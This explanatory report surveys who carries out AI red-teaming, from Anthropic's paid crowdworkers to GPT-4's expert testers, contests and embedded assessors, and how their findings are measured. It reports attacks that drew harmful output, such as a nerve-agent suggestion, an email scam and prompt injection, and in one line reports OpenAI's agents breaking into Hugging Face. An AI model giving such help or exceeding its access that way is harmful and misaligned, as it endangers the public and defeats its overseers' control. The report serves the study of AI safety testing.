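# Who performs AI red-teaming: crowdworkers, domain experts and contractors

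## What is AI red teaming, and who does it?

AI red teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system produce harmful output or reveal a dangerous capability, so that someone can measure or fix the flaw. Red teamers mostly test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly test agents, which are language models that can browse the web, run code and operate other software. Some red teamers are biologists or security specialists, some work for testing firms, some enter contests for prize money, and some have earned small fees for short tasks on an online labour platform. AI developers cite red teamers' results when they release a model.

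Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. Before launch, it pays ten people to spend an afternoon trying to make the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. Each try is an *attack*, whether it takes one message or a long conversation. If the ten people make 200 attacks and a reviewer judges that six ended in dangerous advice, the *attack success rate* is 3%. That rate depends as much on the ten people and the reviewer as on the chatbot. Pharmacists would probably think of questions that students would not, and a reviewer with no medical training might pass a dose that a pharmacist would recognise as lethal.

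A *safeguard* is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help: refusals the developer has trained into it, filters on its inputs or outputs, or staff who monitor accounts and close those that misuse the product. To learn what a model could do for someone who got past these safeguards, developers sometimes build a *helpful-only model*, which answers any request, even a harmful one, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Developers report the test results in a *system card*, a document on the model's tests and risks that they publish at release.

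The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, and American military planners kept the colours during the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term from there to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams tested the security of classified systems in the 1980s, and then to computer security in general. They object that AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a model that already exists, whereas earlier red teams questioned the plan itself, including whether to go ahead. This is a fair complaint about the word, but the narrower activity produces most of the evidence in system cards.

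Even the narrower activity has no settled definition. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, defines it as any structured probing for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, uses the same wording. By November 2025 OpenAI was using a stricter definition, in which red teaming tests particular safeguards. It used "probing" for the work of specialists who try out a model in their own field and score how much it could help. The broader definition is more useful for asking who the testers are, because a developer can give both jobs to the same biologist.

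### What the testing is for

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper from the company, list four goals for outside testing:

- **Discovering new risks.** Testers of GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice.
- **Stress-testing safeguards.** Testers of the image generator DALL-E got sexually explicit pictures past its defences, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.
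- **Adding specialist knowledge.** Scientists judged how well the o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, which a layperson could not have marked.
- **Independent assessment.** People from outside the company give readers less reason to suspect a conflict of interest.

Unlike the other items on this list, independent assessment describes the tester's position rather than a task. A company's own staff cannot provide it, however skilled they are. Independence also varies among outsiders. A tester whom the developer has chosen, paid and bound to secrecy is less independent than one who has bought an ordinary account.

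The list also leaves out producing data, a use of red teaming to which Ahmad and colleagues devote a section of their paper. Red teamers' prompts can seed an automated test that a developer reruns on every later model, at far lower cost. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 expand the testers' prompts into a larger set, then used a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to check that the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. Other developers and vendors use the attacks as training data. However, the automated test may also miss whatever the original testers failed to think of.

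These uses call for different versions of the model. To judge dangerous capability, developers have to remove the safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do, but they have to leave the safeguards on when testing them, preferably in the form customers will get. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-offs. Early versions without safeguards can inform the first rounds of further training, but they are awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Only the released product has every protection in place, including account monitoring, but testing it means waiting until the public can use it too.

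In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state whether their test supports a claim about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models under equal conditions. If a system card reports testing by "experts" without saying which version of the model they tested, readers can't tell which kind of claim the testing supports.

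### Who the testers are

| Kind of tester | Who selects them | Pay | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | The labour platform and the researchers who post the task, usually without a check of specialist knowledge | A small fee per task or per hour | Usually the task instructions and a chat window |
| Invited experts | The developer, for knowledge of a field or region | A fee or free use of the model, where the developer offers it | Early versions, with or without safeguards; sometimes a helpful-only model |
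| Outside organisations (vendors, non-profits, government institutes) | The developer agrees terms with the organisation, which picks its own staff, sometimes subject to the developer's approval | Contract fees for vendors; donations or fees for non-profits; public money for institutes | Whatever the agreement allows, from a near-final model to versions without safeguards |
| Contest and bounty participants | Themselves in an open contest; the organiser in a private one | A reward only for success | Usually a model with its safeguards on, sometimes before release |
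| Developers' own staff | Their employer | Salary | Potentially everything |

Some testers fit more than one category. Gray Swan, a company that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, runs private evaluations for AI developers and a public contest platform called the Arena. In a press release, Gray Swan (2026) says that the Arena has more than 23,000 red teamers, and that the company pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them. According to *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, one contestant, a 23-year-old security engineer, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge. Gray Swan uses what contestants type to train an automated attacker and a filter that it sells. Zico Kolter, one of the founders, sits on the board of the OpenAI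 Foundation, and OpenAI is a Gray Swan client.

Pay varies just as much among the outside organisations. OpenAI offers every outside assessor money or free use of its models and says that no payment depends on the result, but some decline. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models. Developers can remain involved even when the tester declines payment. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a version without the usual restraints. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids testers to reveal what they learned without permission, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

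Testing by a company's own staff gets less attention than outside testing, although it can start earlier and go deeper. When Microsoft was preparing to build GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, it gathered more than 20 specialists from its legal, policy, security and engineering teams to explore the raw model. In a second round, more than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat week by week. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this round found risks that the first had not, because some problems only appear once a model is built into a product.

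### From crowdworkers to embedded assessors

Early red-teaming of conversational systems relied on crowdworkers. Starting in 2019, researchers at Facebook paid them to write offensive messages that an automatic filter would miss, and in 2022 Anthropic hired crowdworkers to attack its own language models in conversation. The same year DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to replace human attackers by having one language model write about 500,000 opening questions to draw offensive replies from another. The questions worked about as well as, or better than, human-written ones from earlier research.

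Invited experts also began red teaming in 2022. OpenAI dates its outside red teaming from the launch of DALL-E 2 that year, and that August it began recruiting the 41 researchers and professionals who tested GPT-4. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity specialists.

Members of the public later returned to red teaming as volunteers or for prizes. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, took part in what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. Bounties, which pay only for a qualifying flaw, moved towards narrower and more dangerous subjects. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single attack that would defeat its safeguards on all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the same top reward in April 2026, and three months later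 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme pays like a contest, but it selects participants by application, as an expert panel would, and requires them all to sign an NDA.

Outside organisations have taken part in red teaming since GPT-4, but their role grew from 2024, when the American and British governments' AI safety institutes began testing models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which uses the institutes' newer names, describes the testing agreements as voluntary. In a survey reply to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed both institutes among its testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It also said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model.

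One change in 2026 was automation. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), the company claims that practice against GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 its most robust release so far. OpenAI's researchers argued that human teams could no longer keep up with every kind of attack on agents.

The other was pressure to give outsiders more access. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers them source code, training data and conversations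 with OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Critics said the terms were much more restrictive than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the teams and can choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but one of the assessors, the non-profit Transluce, supports its objection. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve the non-profit's staff and that their access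 is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce was not due to start its six weeks on site until early December. Its main task there is to review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, which is closer to an audit than to an attack.

### Finding a flaw and not finding one

In the pharmacy example, the six successful attacks prove that the chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose. A pharmacist can check this by reading the six conversations, without knowing how skilled the ten testers were. If all 200 attacks had failed, the chatbot might be safe, but the strength of that evidence would depend on how good the search was. The testers might have known too little about medicines or run out of time, or the reviewer might have missed a bad answer. The chain might also have changed the chatbot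 after the test.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that red teaming alone cannot quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content, or how severe the harm would be. The pharmacy cannot work out how often an ordinary customer will get a bad answer from six that people were trying hard to get.

Failed attempts can mislead evaluators when they measure a model's capabilities as well as when they attack its safeguards. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models tried to work their way through a simulated computer network. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the largest budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the models. OpenAI advises reporting the score as a lower bound in such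 cases.

Low attack success rates need to be interpreted with the same care. In December 2026 Gray Swan published results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives success rates across 15 attacks of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that Argon withstands those 15 attacks far better than Nemotron does, but weaker evidence about how it would handle other attacks. How much weaker depends on how well the 15 cover what a determined attacker would try. Gray Swan draws on its contestants to find new kinds of attack, which should improve that coverage.

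## How were crowdworkers recruited and paid, and what did they find?

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models. It published almost 39,000 of their attacks and described who the workers were, what they earned and what they missed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) built on methods that researchers at Facebook and Google had tried on smaller or less polished systems.

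### Earlier crowds at Facebook and Google

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but that an automatic classifier would mark as safe. Workers could score up to five points a round, with two tries for each point. The points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. After collecting 1,000 offensive messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and asked crowdworkers to try to fool the new version. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

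The falling scores showed only that the classifier was getting better at catching single messages, though by then it looked fairly robust. The researchers retrained it once more, on the third round's messages, then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply to it. The average score rose to 2.89 despite the retraining, because a reply that looks harmless alone can be cruel in context.

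Instructions also affected what people wrote. The researchers asked some workers only to write offensive messages, without trying to fool a classifier. In a sample of 100 of these messages, 13 contained profanity, compared with none of 100 messages written to fool the classifier. The messages written to fool it relied more on figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected 5,784 conversations, known as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, in which crowdworkers tried to goad a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After each reply, the worker guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe, and three other people later checked the labels. The researchers trained a filter on most of the conversations and tested it on some they had held back. Without a filter, Facebook's chatbot gave acceptable replies 55.0%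 of the time. An older filter raised that to 87.2%, and the new one to 94.4%. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States. Xu and colleagues also warned that by requiring several people to agree, they might have missed offence that only a minority group would recognise.

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, collected 8,000 safety conversations for Google's conversational language model of the same name. The participants were employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States. Some conversations were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the participants deliberately tried to provoke unsafe statements. Google's researchers had written rules that LaMDA should never break, such as not inciting hatred. Other crowdworkers, whom Thoppilan and colleagues describe as demographically diverse, judged each reply against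 these rules. A reply passed if, for each rule, at least two of three judges found no violation.

Anthropic followed Facebook in giving workers open-ended instructions and, like Google, offered them an optional demographic survey. But it gave them no list of rules and let them decide what counted as harmful.

### Recruitment and pay at Anthropic

Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people complete short tasks for a fixed fee, and 17 came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Anthropic did not know whether any of the workers had specialist knowledge.

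Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. According to Ganguli and colleagues, workers could finish at least two sets an hour, and two sets paid $15 to $19. California's minimum wage was $15 an hour at the time, so workers on the lowest rate earned less than that if they finished fewer than two sets an hour. Someone who finished three would have earned at least $22.50, more than the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid on Upwork. Paying by the set rewarded speed, which affected the attacks that Anthropic received.

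Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 an attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the whole dataset, including engineers' time and computing, cost at least ten times as much.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic chose workers for the wider project that included the red teaming, in which some workers attacked the models and others asked them for ordinary help. The researchers invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a good record on the site. About 20 of them soon produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these prolific workers' conversations instead of vetting everyone, and listed those whose writing was varied and sophisticated as "select" workers. They assumed that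 people who wrote well would also judge the model's replies well.

Anthropic kept in touch with the select workers by email and on Slack, a workplace chat service. When workers reported that one kind of model was slow to reply, which cut their hourly earnings, Anthropic raised the fee. It also tried workers outside the United States but found their conversations considerably worse. Bai and colleagues based that judgement on spot checks and did no systematic study, so the evidence for excluding most of the world's potential testers is weak.

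### What a worker did

A red-teaming task on Anthropic's interface had five steps:

1. The worker read a warning about upsetting content and an instruction to get the AI "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic listed some example topics, encouraged creativity, and asked workers to avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per conversation.
2. Before starting, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack.
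3. The worker sent a message and received two possible replies. The worker chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there.
4. After about four exchanges, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Many people stopped sooner.
5. After five conversations, usually on five different topics, the worker was paid and could start another set.

Showing workers two replies to each message gave them twice as many chances to catch a harmful one. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same message can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Each choice between the two replies also gave Anthropic a labelled pair, which it used to train a *preference model*, a program that scores how harmless a reply is.

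The workers did not know which model they were attacking. Anthropic assigned them at random to one of four types, each in three sizes:

- a plain language model, set up to hold a conversation;
- the same model with 14 example conversations that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that wrote 16 replies each time, of which the worker saw only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful (*rejection sampling*);
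- a model trained to produce replies that the preference model scored highly (*reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF).

The number of attacks varied widely between models. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 were against the largest model with example conversations, because Anthropic needed them to train the preference model.

### What the attacks showed

On average, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. They had the most trouble attacking models that used rejection sampling, although Ganguli and colleagues thought these models were often harmless only because they were evasive.

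The most surprising result was that the example conversations made no clear difference against the crowdworkers, although they had made models much less toxic in an earlier test with a fixed set of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than people who could adapt their attacks as they went along. This strongly supports using human testers, even untrained ones, since the earlier test had made the examples look more effective than they were.

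The best-known result was that larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while size made little difference to the other three types of model. The trend is clear in the preference model's harmlessness scores, but not in the workers' own ratings. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to earn high scores from the preference model, so good scores were to be expected. Scores from a judge that had played no part in the training would be more convincing evidence that larger RLHF models are safer.

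Anthropic hired reviewers on Upwork to label 1,000 of the attacks by topic. The most common categories were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Of these five, attacks about non-violent wrongdoing succeeded most often, perhaps because they were subtler. Reviewers labelled many attacks "other" because they fitted none of the 20 categories. Workers told to go through a fixed list of harms might not have tried these attacks.

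### Fifty people and their shortcuts

About 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. They averaged roughly 620 conversations each, or more than 60 hours' work at two sets an hour, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The total therefore gives a misleading idea of how many people did most of the work. The 50 or so most active workers also had far more practice than most invited experts could get in an afternoon.

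Practice did not always lead to better attacks. Some workers sent the same sentence repeatedly, changing only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where workers earn more by completing tasks faster. The fee was the same whether a worker spent twenty minutes on an original attack or one minute on a copy. The repeated attacks remained in the published dataset, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

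Workers also varied in skill, and the researchers estimated that some were much better than average at drawing out harmful replies while others were much worse. This could have distorted the comparison between models. If the best attackers had happened to spend most of their time on the plain model, for example, it would have looked more vulnerable to attack than it was.

Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a statistical model that estimated each worker's ability and adjusted for how harmful the planned attack was and which platform the worker came from. The main results still held. This is a good defence of the comparison between models, especially as Anthropic had assigned the models at random. However, correcting for skill would not reveal a weakness that none of the 50 busiest workers thought to test.

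### How far people agreed on success

To see whether people agreed on which attacks succeeded, Anthropic took 500 attacks on each of two models and had three reviewers rate each one on the same scale from 0 to 4. The researchers then compared the reviewers' ratings with one another and with the attacker's.

They measured agreement with *Fleiss's kappa*, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two reviewers at the pharmacy chain each mark 5% of the chatbot's conversations as dangerous, choosing them at random without reading. They will still agree about 90% of the time, because both pass nearly everything. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

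κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless reviewers would score 0, and reviewers who always agreed would score 1. A negative score means that people agreed less often than they would by chance.

Anthropic's four raters had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. Part of the disagreement came from the scale, since the usual form of kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure (anything lower), kappa rose to 0.49. If raters had called half the attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Excluding the attacker's own rating raised kappa further, to 0.55, which suggests that attackers judged their work somewhat differently from the other raters.

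Other crowdsourced projects had similar trouble with agreement. Xu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Bai and colleagues reported the percentage of cases in which Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers preferred the same reply, without correcting for chance.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Type of offensive language | Alpha 0.41 |
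| Xu and colleagues | Offensive or not | Alpha 0.53 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success from 0 to 4, attacker and three reviewers | Kappa 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success or failure, attacker and three reviewers | Kappa 0.49 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success or failure, three reviewers only | Kappa 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two replies, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% (guessing would give about 50%) |

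The 63% comes from only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unusually hard. Still, the figure gives little support to their assumption that good writers would be good judges.

Disagreement is a bigger problem for reporting a success rate than for training. In training, a developer can tolerate a lot of random disagreement because individual mistakes tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons. Anthropic's largest preference model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Mistakes that the crowdworkers shared would not cancel out. In reporting, two developers could publish different success rates for equally safe models just because one had hired stricter reviewers.

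### What the crowd missed

Ganguli and colleagues report gaps in what the crowdworkers found. The models had also been trained on Python code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. They had left code out of the instructions to leave room for creativity, and they admit that they did not know how to balance guidance with creative freedom. Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, also found a class of successful attacks on the RLHF models that the tens of thousands of paid attempts in the published data had not exposed.

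Workers sometimes asked questions whose answers they may not have been able to judge, such as how to make a weapon or an illegal drug. They could have given a 4 to instructions that sounded confident but were useless. The researchers suggested bringing in organisations with relevant expertise.

Personal information caused a similar problem, because a worker with only a chat window could not tell a leaked address from an invented one. In 916 attacks, workers tried to make a model reveal details such as addresses and identity numbers. Researchers looked into some of the replies and found that the model had apparently made the details up. In one case they confirmed that the address did not exist, but they found social security and driving licence numbers hard to check.

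Anthropic's efforts to protect its workers may have created other gaps. It consulted people who look after content moderators, the staff who review disturbing posts for social media companies. On their advice, it warned workers clearly about the content, suggested regular breaks and told them to choose only topics within their own tolerance for risk. No topic was compulsory, so a person who had experienced abuse, for instance, never had to write about it.

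This was a sensible way to treat people who were earning less than $2 a conversation, but it makes the dataset harder to interpret. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common topics. Workers may not have thought of them or may have preferred to avoid them, and the counts don't show which. A low count is not evidence that the models were safe on that subject. A developer who needs those topics covered has to ask people who have agreed to work on them, and support those people properly.

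Anthropic took more care over the reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks. It hired them through Upwork, paid them by the hour, let them preview and skip conversations, and gave them a shared Slack channel. The advisers had recommended paying for time rather than setting quotas, but the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks were still paid piece rates. In a survey of the reviewers, "upset" averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and "attentive" averaged 1.73. These results are somewhat reassuring, but only 15 people received the survey, and it is better evidence about the effects of reading attacks than of writing them.

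Only 115 of the 324 workers answered the demographic survey. Of those respondents, about two-thirds had at least a college degree, compared with about a third of the American population. None was under 25, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link the answers to the attacks or tell whether, for example, older workers tried different topics or Black workers rated racist replies more severely. Google DeepMind's later STAR study, covered below, examined testers' backgrounds.

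### What became of the attacks

Anthropic used the attacks in training. Its first large dataset contained 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, each a pair of replies with the worse one marked, and 44,000 comparisons from workers who had asked for ordinary help. Anthropic trained a preference model on both sets, then used that model's scores to train its assistant. The resulting assistant was much less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness.

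Workers always continued from the more harmful reply, so their conversations grew more harmful as they went on. This was useful for exploring how badly a model could behave, but the data contained few examples of a model handling a hostile conversation well. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply instead. In the last stage of the project, when Anthropic was updating its models about once a week, it collected 22,000 new comparisons on helpfulness and none from red teaming.

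Anthropic released the attacks publicly in August 2022. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that someone could use them to train a deliberately harmful model, and that journalists might pick out the worst replies. They decided that the benefits to other researchers outweighed these risks, since few could afford to collect such data themselves. They hoped that people would use the attacks to build filters and to automate red teaming. DeepMind had already used Facebook's conversations as the starting point for its automated attacker.

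In 2026, companies were still collecting attacks from many people and training models on them, at least through contests such as those on Gray Swan's Arena. But a contestant who fails to break a model usually earns nothing, whereas a Mechanical Turk worker received at least $1.50 for a conversation even if the model refused everything.

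## How were outside experts chosen for GPT-4 and later models?

Anthropic's crowdworkers could not always judge the technical answers they got from the model. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as models improve, because people need more knowledge to judge the output. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which was stronger than any language model it had released, in August 2022 and began recruiting outside specialists to test it that month.

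Developers also had reason to invite experts when a model gained new abilities. They usually measure a model with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions scored the same way for every model. A new ability may have no good benchmark, and the developer may not know what to put in one. If the pharmacy chain's chatbot became able to read photographs of prescriptions, for instance, nobody could write a good test until some pharmacists had tried it and seen how it went wrong. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers particularly valuable in this situation.

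Both arguments are sensible, but OpenAI supports them with reasoning rather than measurements. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, says that some high-risk areas "require expertise to evaluate", but it does not compare experts with crowdworkers on the same model. Experts also did not replace less specialised testers. OpenAI had the workers who ranked GPT-4's replies for training try to get round its safeguards, and it trained the model on the results.

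### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI says it engaged more than 50 experts on GPT-4. The figure of 41 given earlier may count only the people who tested the model, while the larger figure may also include advisers. Most came from 13 fields, among them chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier AI systems had shown risks there and partly because users were interested in them. Its staff first guessed which areas were most dangerous, had experts test those, adjusted the list, and repeated the process as they added safeguards.

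*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen members of the team. The experts each worked 10 to 40 hours over several months. OpenAI paid most of the interviewees about $100 an hour, or $1,000 to $4,000 in total. That is five times the hourly rate Anthropic paid on Upwork, although Anthropic's busiest crowdworkers worked more hours.

Murgia reports that Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, and that the model also found a place that could make it. She mentions no laboratory test, so the finding depends on White's judgement as a chemist. OpenAI used the finding to stop the public version from giving such answers.

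### Who was missing from the team

OpenAI acknowledged that picking testers for their research or experience in the chosen fields favoured people with a lot of higher education or time in industry. Testers also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. OpenAI thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding researchers favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

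The people Murgia interviewed fit this description. Of the 14 she names, ten had a university or college affiliation and nine were in the United States. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. The 14 are the best available evidence of the team's makeup, though they were not a random sample because they had to be willing to talk to a journalist.

This bias matters more for finding risks than for judging them. White's opinion of a chemical compound is no less reliable because he works at an American university. But people with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same danger, and adding more of them won't help much. If the pharmacy chain recruited only pharmacists, they would probably test drug interactions thoroughly but might not think of the question a frightened parent would ask.

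### Labenz's account

Nathan Labenz's November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* gives a much less flattering picture of the project. Labenz had co-founded Waymark, a video software company and OpenAI customer that received a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022. The model impressed him so much that he asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI let him join the red team, so at least one member had volunteered.

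According to Labenz, the team had only about 30 participants. Half were engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little direction, coaching or feedback. He heard that others were earning $100 an hour, but nobody at OpenAI mentioned payment to him, and he never asked for any. He says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, or roughly 640 hours. Murgia's article names him as an interviewee but gives a range of 10 to 40 hours, so either her range excludes him or his estimate is too high.

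The difference between 30 participants and more than 50 is easier to explain. OpenAI removed Labenz after about two months, for reasons covered below, and could have recruited more people as testing continued into 2023. Labenz might also have counted only the members he knew about.

Other sources support some of what Labenz says. Murgia's interviewees confirm the usual rate of pay. OpenAI also acknowledges that its experts found the base model, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions, hard to use effectively. Labenz tested a version that was easier to use, but he similarly thought testers repeatedly underestimated GPT-4, mostly because they wrote prompts that kept it from reasoning step by step. A chemist can recognize a dangerous answer without knowing how to prompt the model to give its best one.

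He is the only source for the claims that half the team was disengaged and that OpenAI gave little guidance. He says he worked "almost entirely alone", which must have limited what he saw of the others. He also wrote a year later, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, when any story about the company's safety work was sure to get attention.

Labenz had told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's release, and his essay says the company has since earned a lot of his trust. But he worried about the next generation of models, because nothing he saw on the red team suggested that OpenAI would be able to control them. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version failed his test question about killing as many people as possible. He also reports that one of his attacks, which got the model to run a targeted email scam, worked on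 every version of GPT-4 until a new one in November 2023. If so, OpenAI did not always fix the flaws its testers found.

### What other members thought

Many of the people Murgia interviewed said that OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously. Maarten Sap, an expert on toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the company had done a good job of removing overt toxicity. He tried hard to get GPT-4 to persuade him to go to conversion therapy, and it pushed back. But he still found bias in how it portrayed different genders. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had not expected GPT-4 to give such detailed help with a cyberattack on military systems. But she and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during testing.

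These comments contradict Labenz less than they might seem to, because Sap and Kahn were mainly describing the model, whereas Labenz's harshest remarks were about how OpenAI ran the project. A model can become safer even if half its testers do very little, as long as the other half find flaws and the developer fixes them.

Several members wanted testing to continue after the release. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who had examined whether GPT-4 could help with crime, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people use them. She proposed a public register of incidents, like those for consumer fraud.

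Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the red team, objected to the scope of the exercise. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023), he argued that traditional red teaming mostly protects the system being tested, whereas GPT-4 could damage public institutions and trust. He was also exploring a different way of choosing people, by paying a representative sample of the public to decide where the limits on AI should be. Such a panel would be unlikely to identify a new nerve agent, but it would reduce the influence of academics and AI firms over which risks get attention.

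### A standing network

After GPT-4, OpenAI began to move away from recruiting a new group of experts before each major release. OpenAI (2023) announced the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool it could call on at any stage of a model's development, and took applications until 1 December that year. The call listed 26 fields, including child safety, anthropology, finance and linguistics. OpenAI wanted people with demonstrated expertise, a passion for AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted people from a wide range of countries, members of underrepresented groups and speakers of more than one language. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI.

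These criteria directly address the biases OpenAI had admitted in its GPT-4 team. The rule on conflicts of interest might also have excluded Labenz, whose company OpenAI was about to feature on its website as an early adopter of its technology. Ahmad and colleagues later described a related problem, that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

OpenAI chose which Network members to invite to each project, paid them for their time and required an NDA. Members could contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, which makes it easier for a practising doctor or lawyer to take part. But five hours is not long to learn how to test a language model, especially for someone who has never used one. If Labenz was right that poor prompting led the GPT-4 team to underestimate the model, the Network's terms did little to prevent the same mistake.

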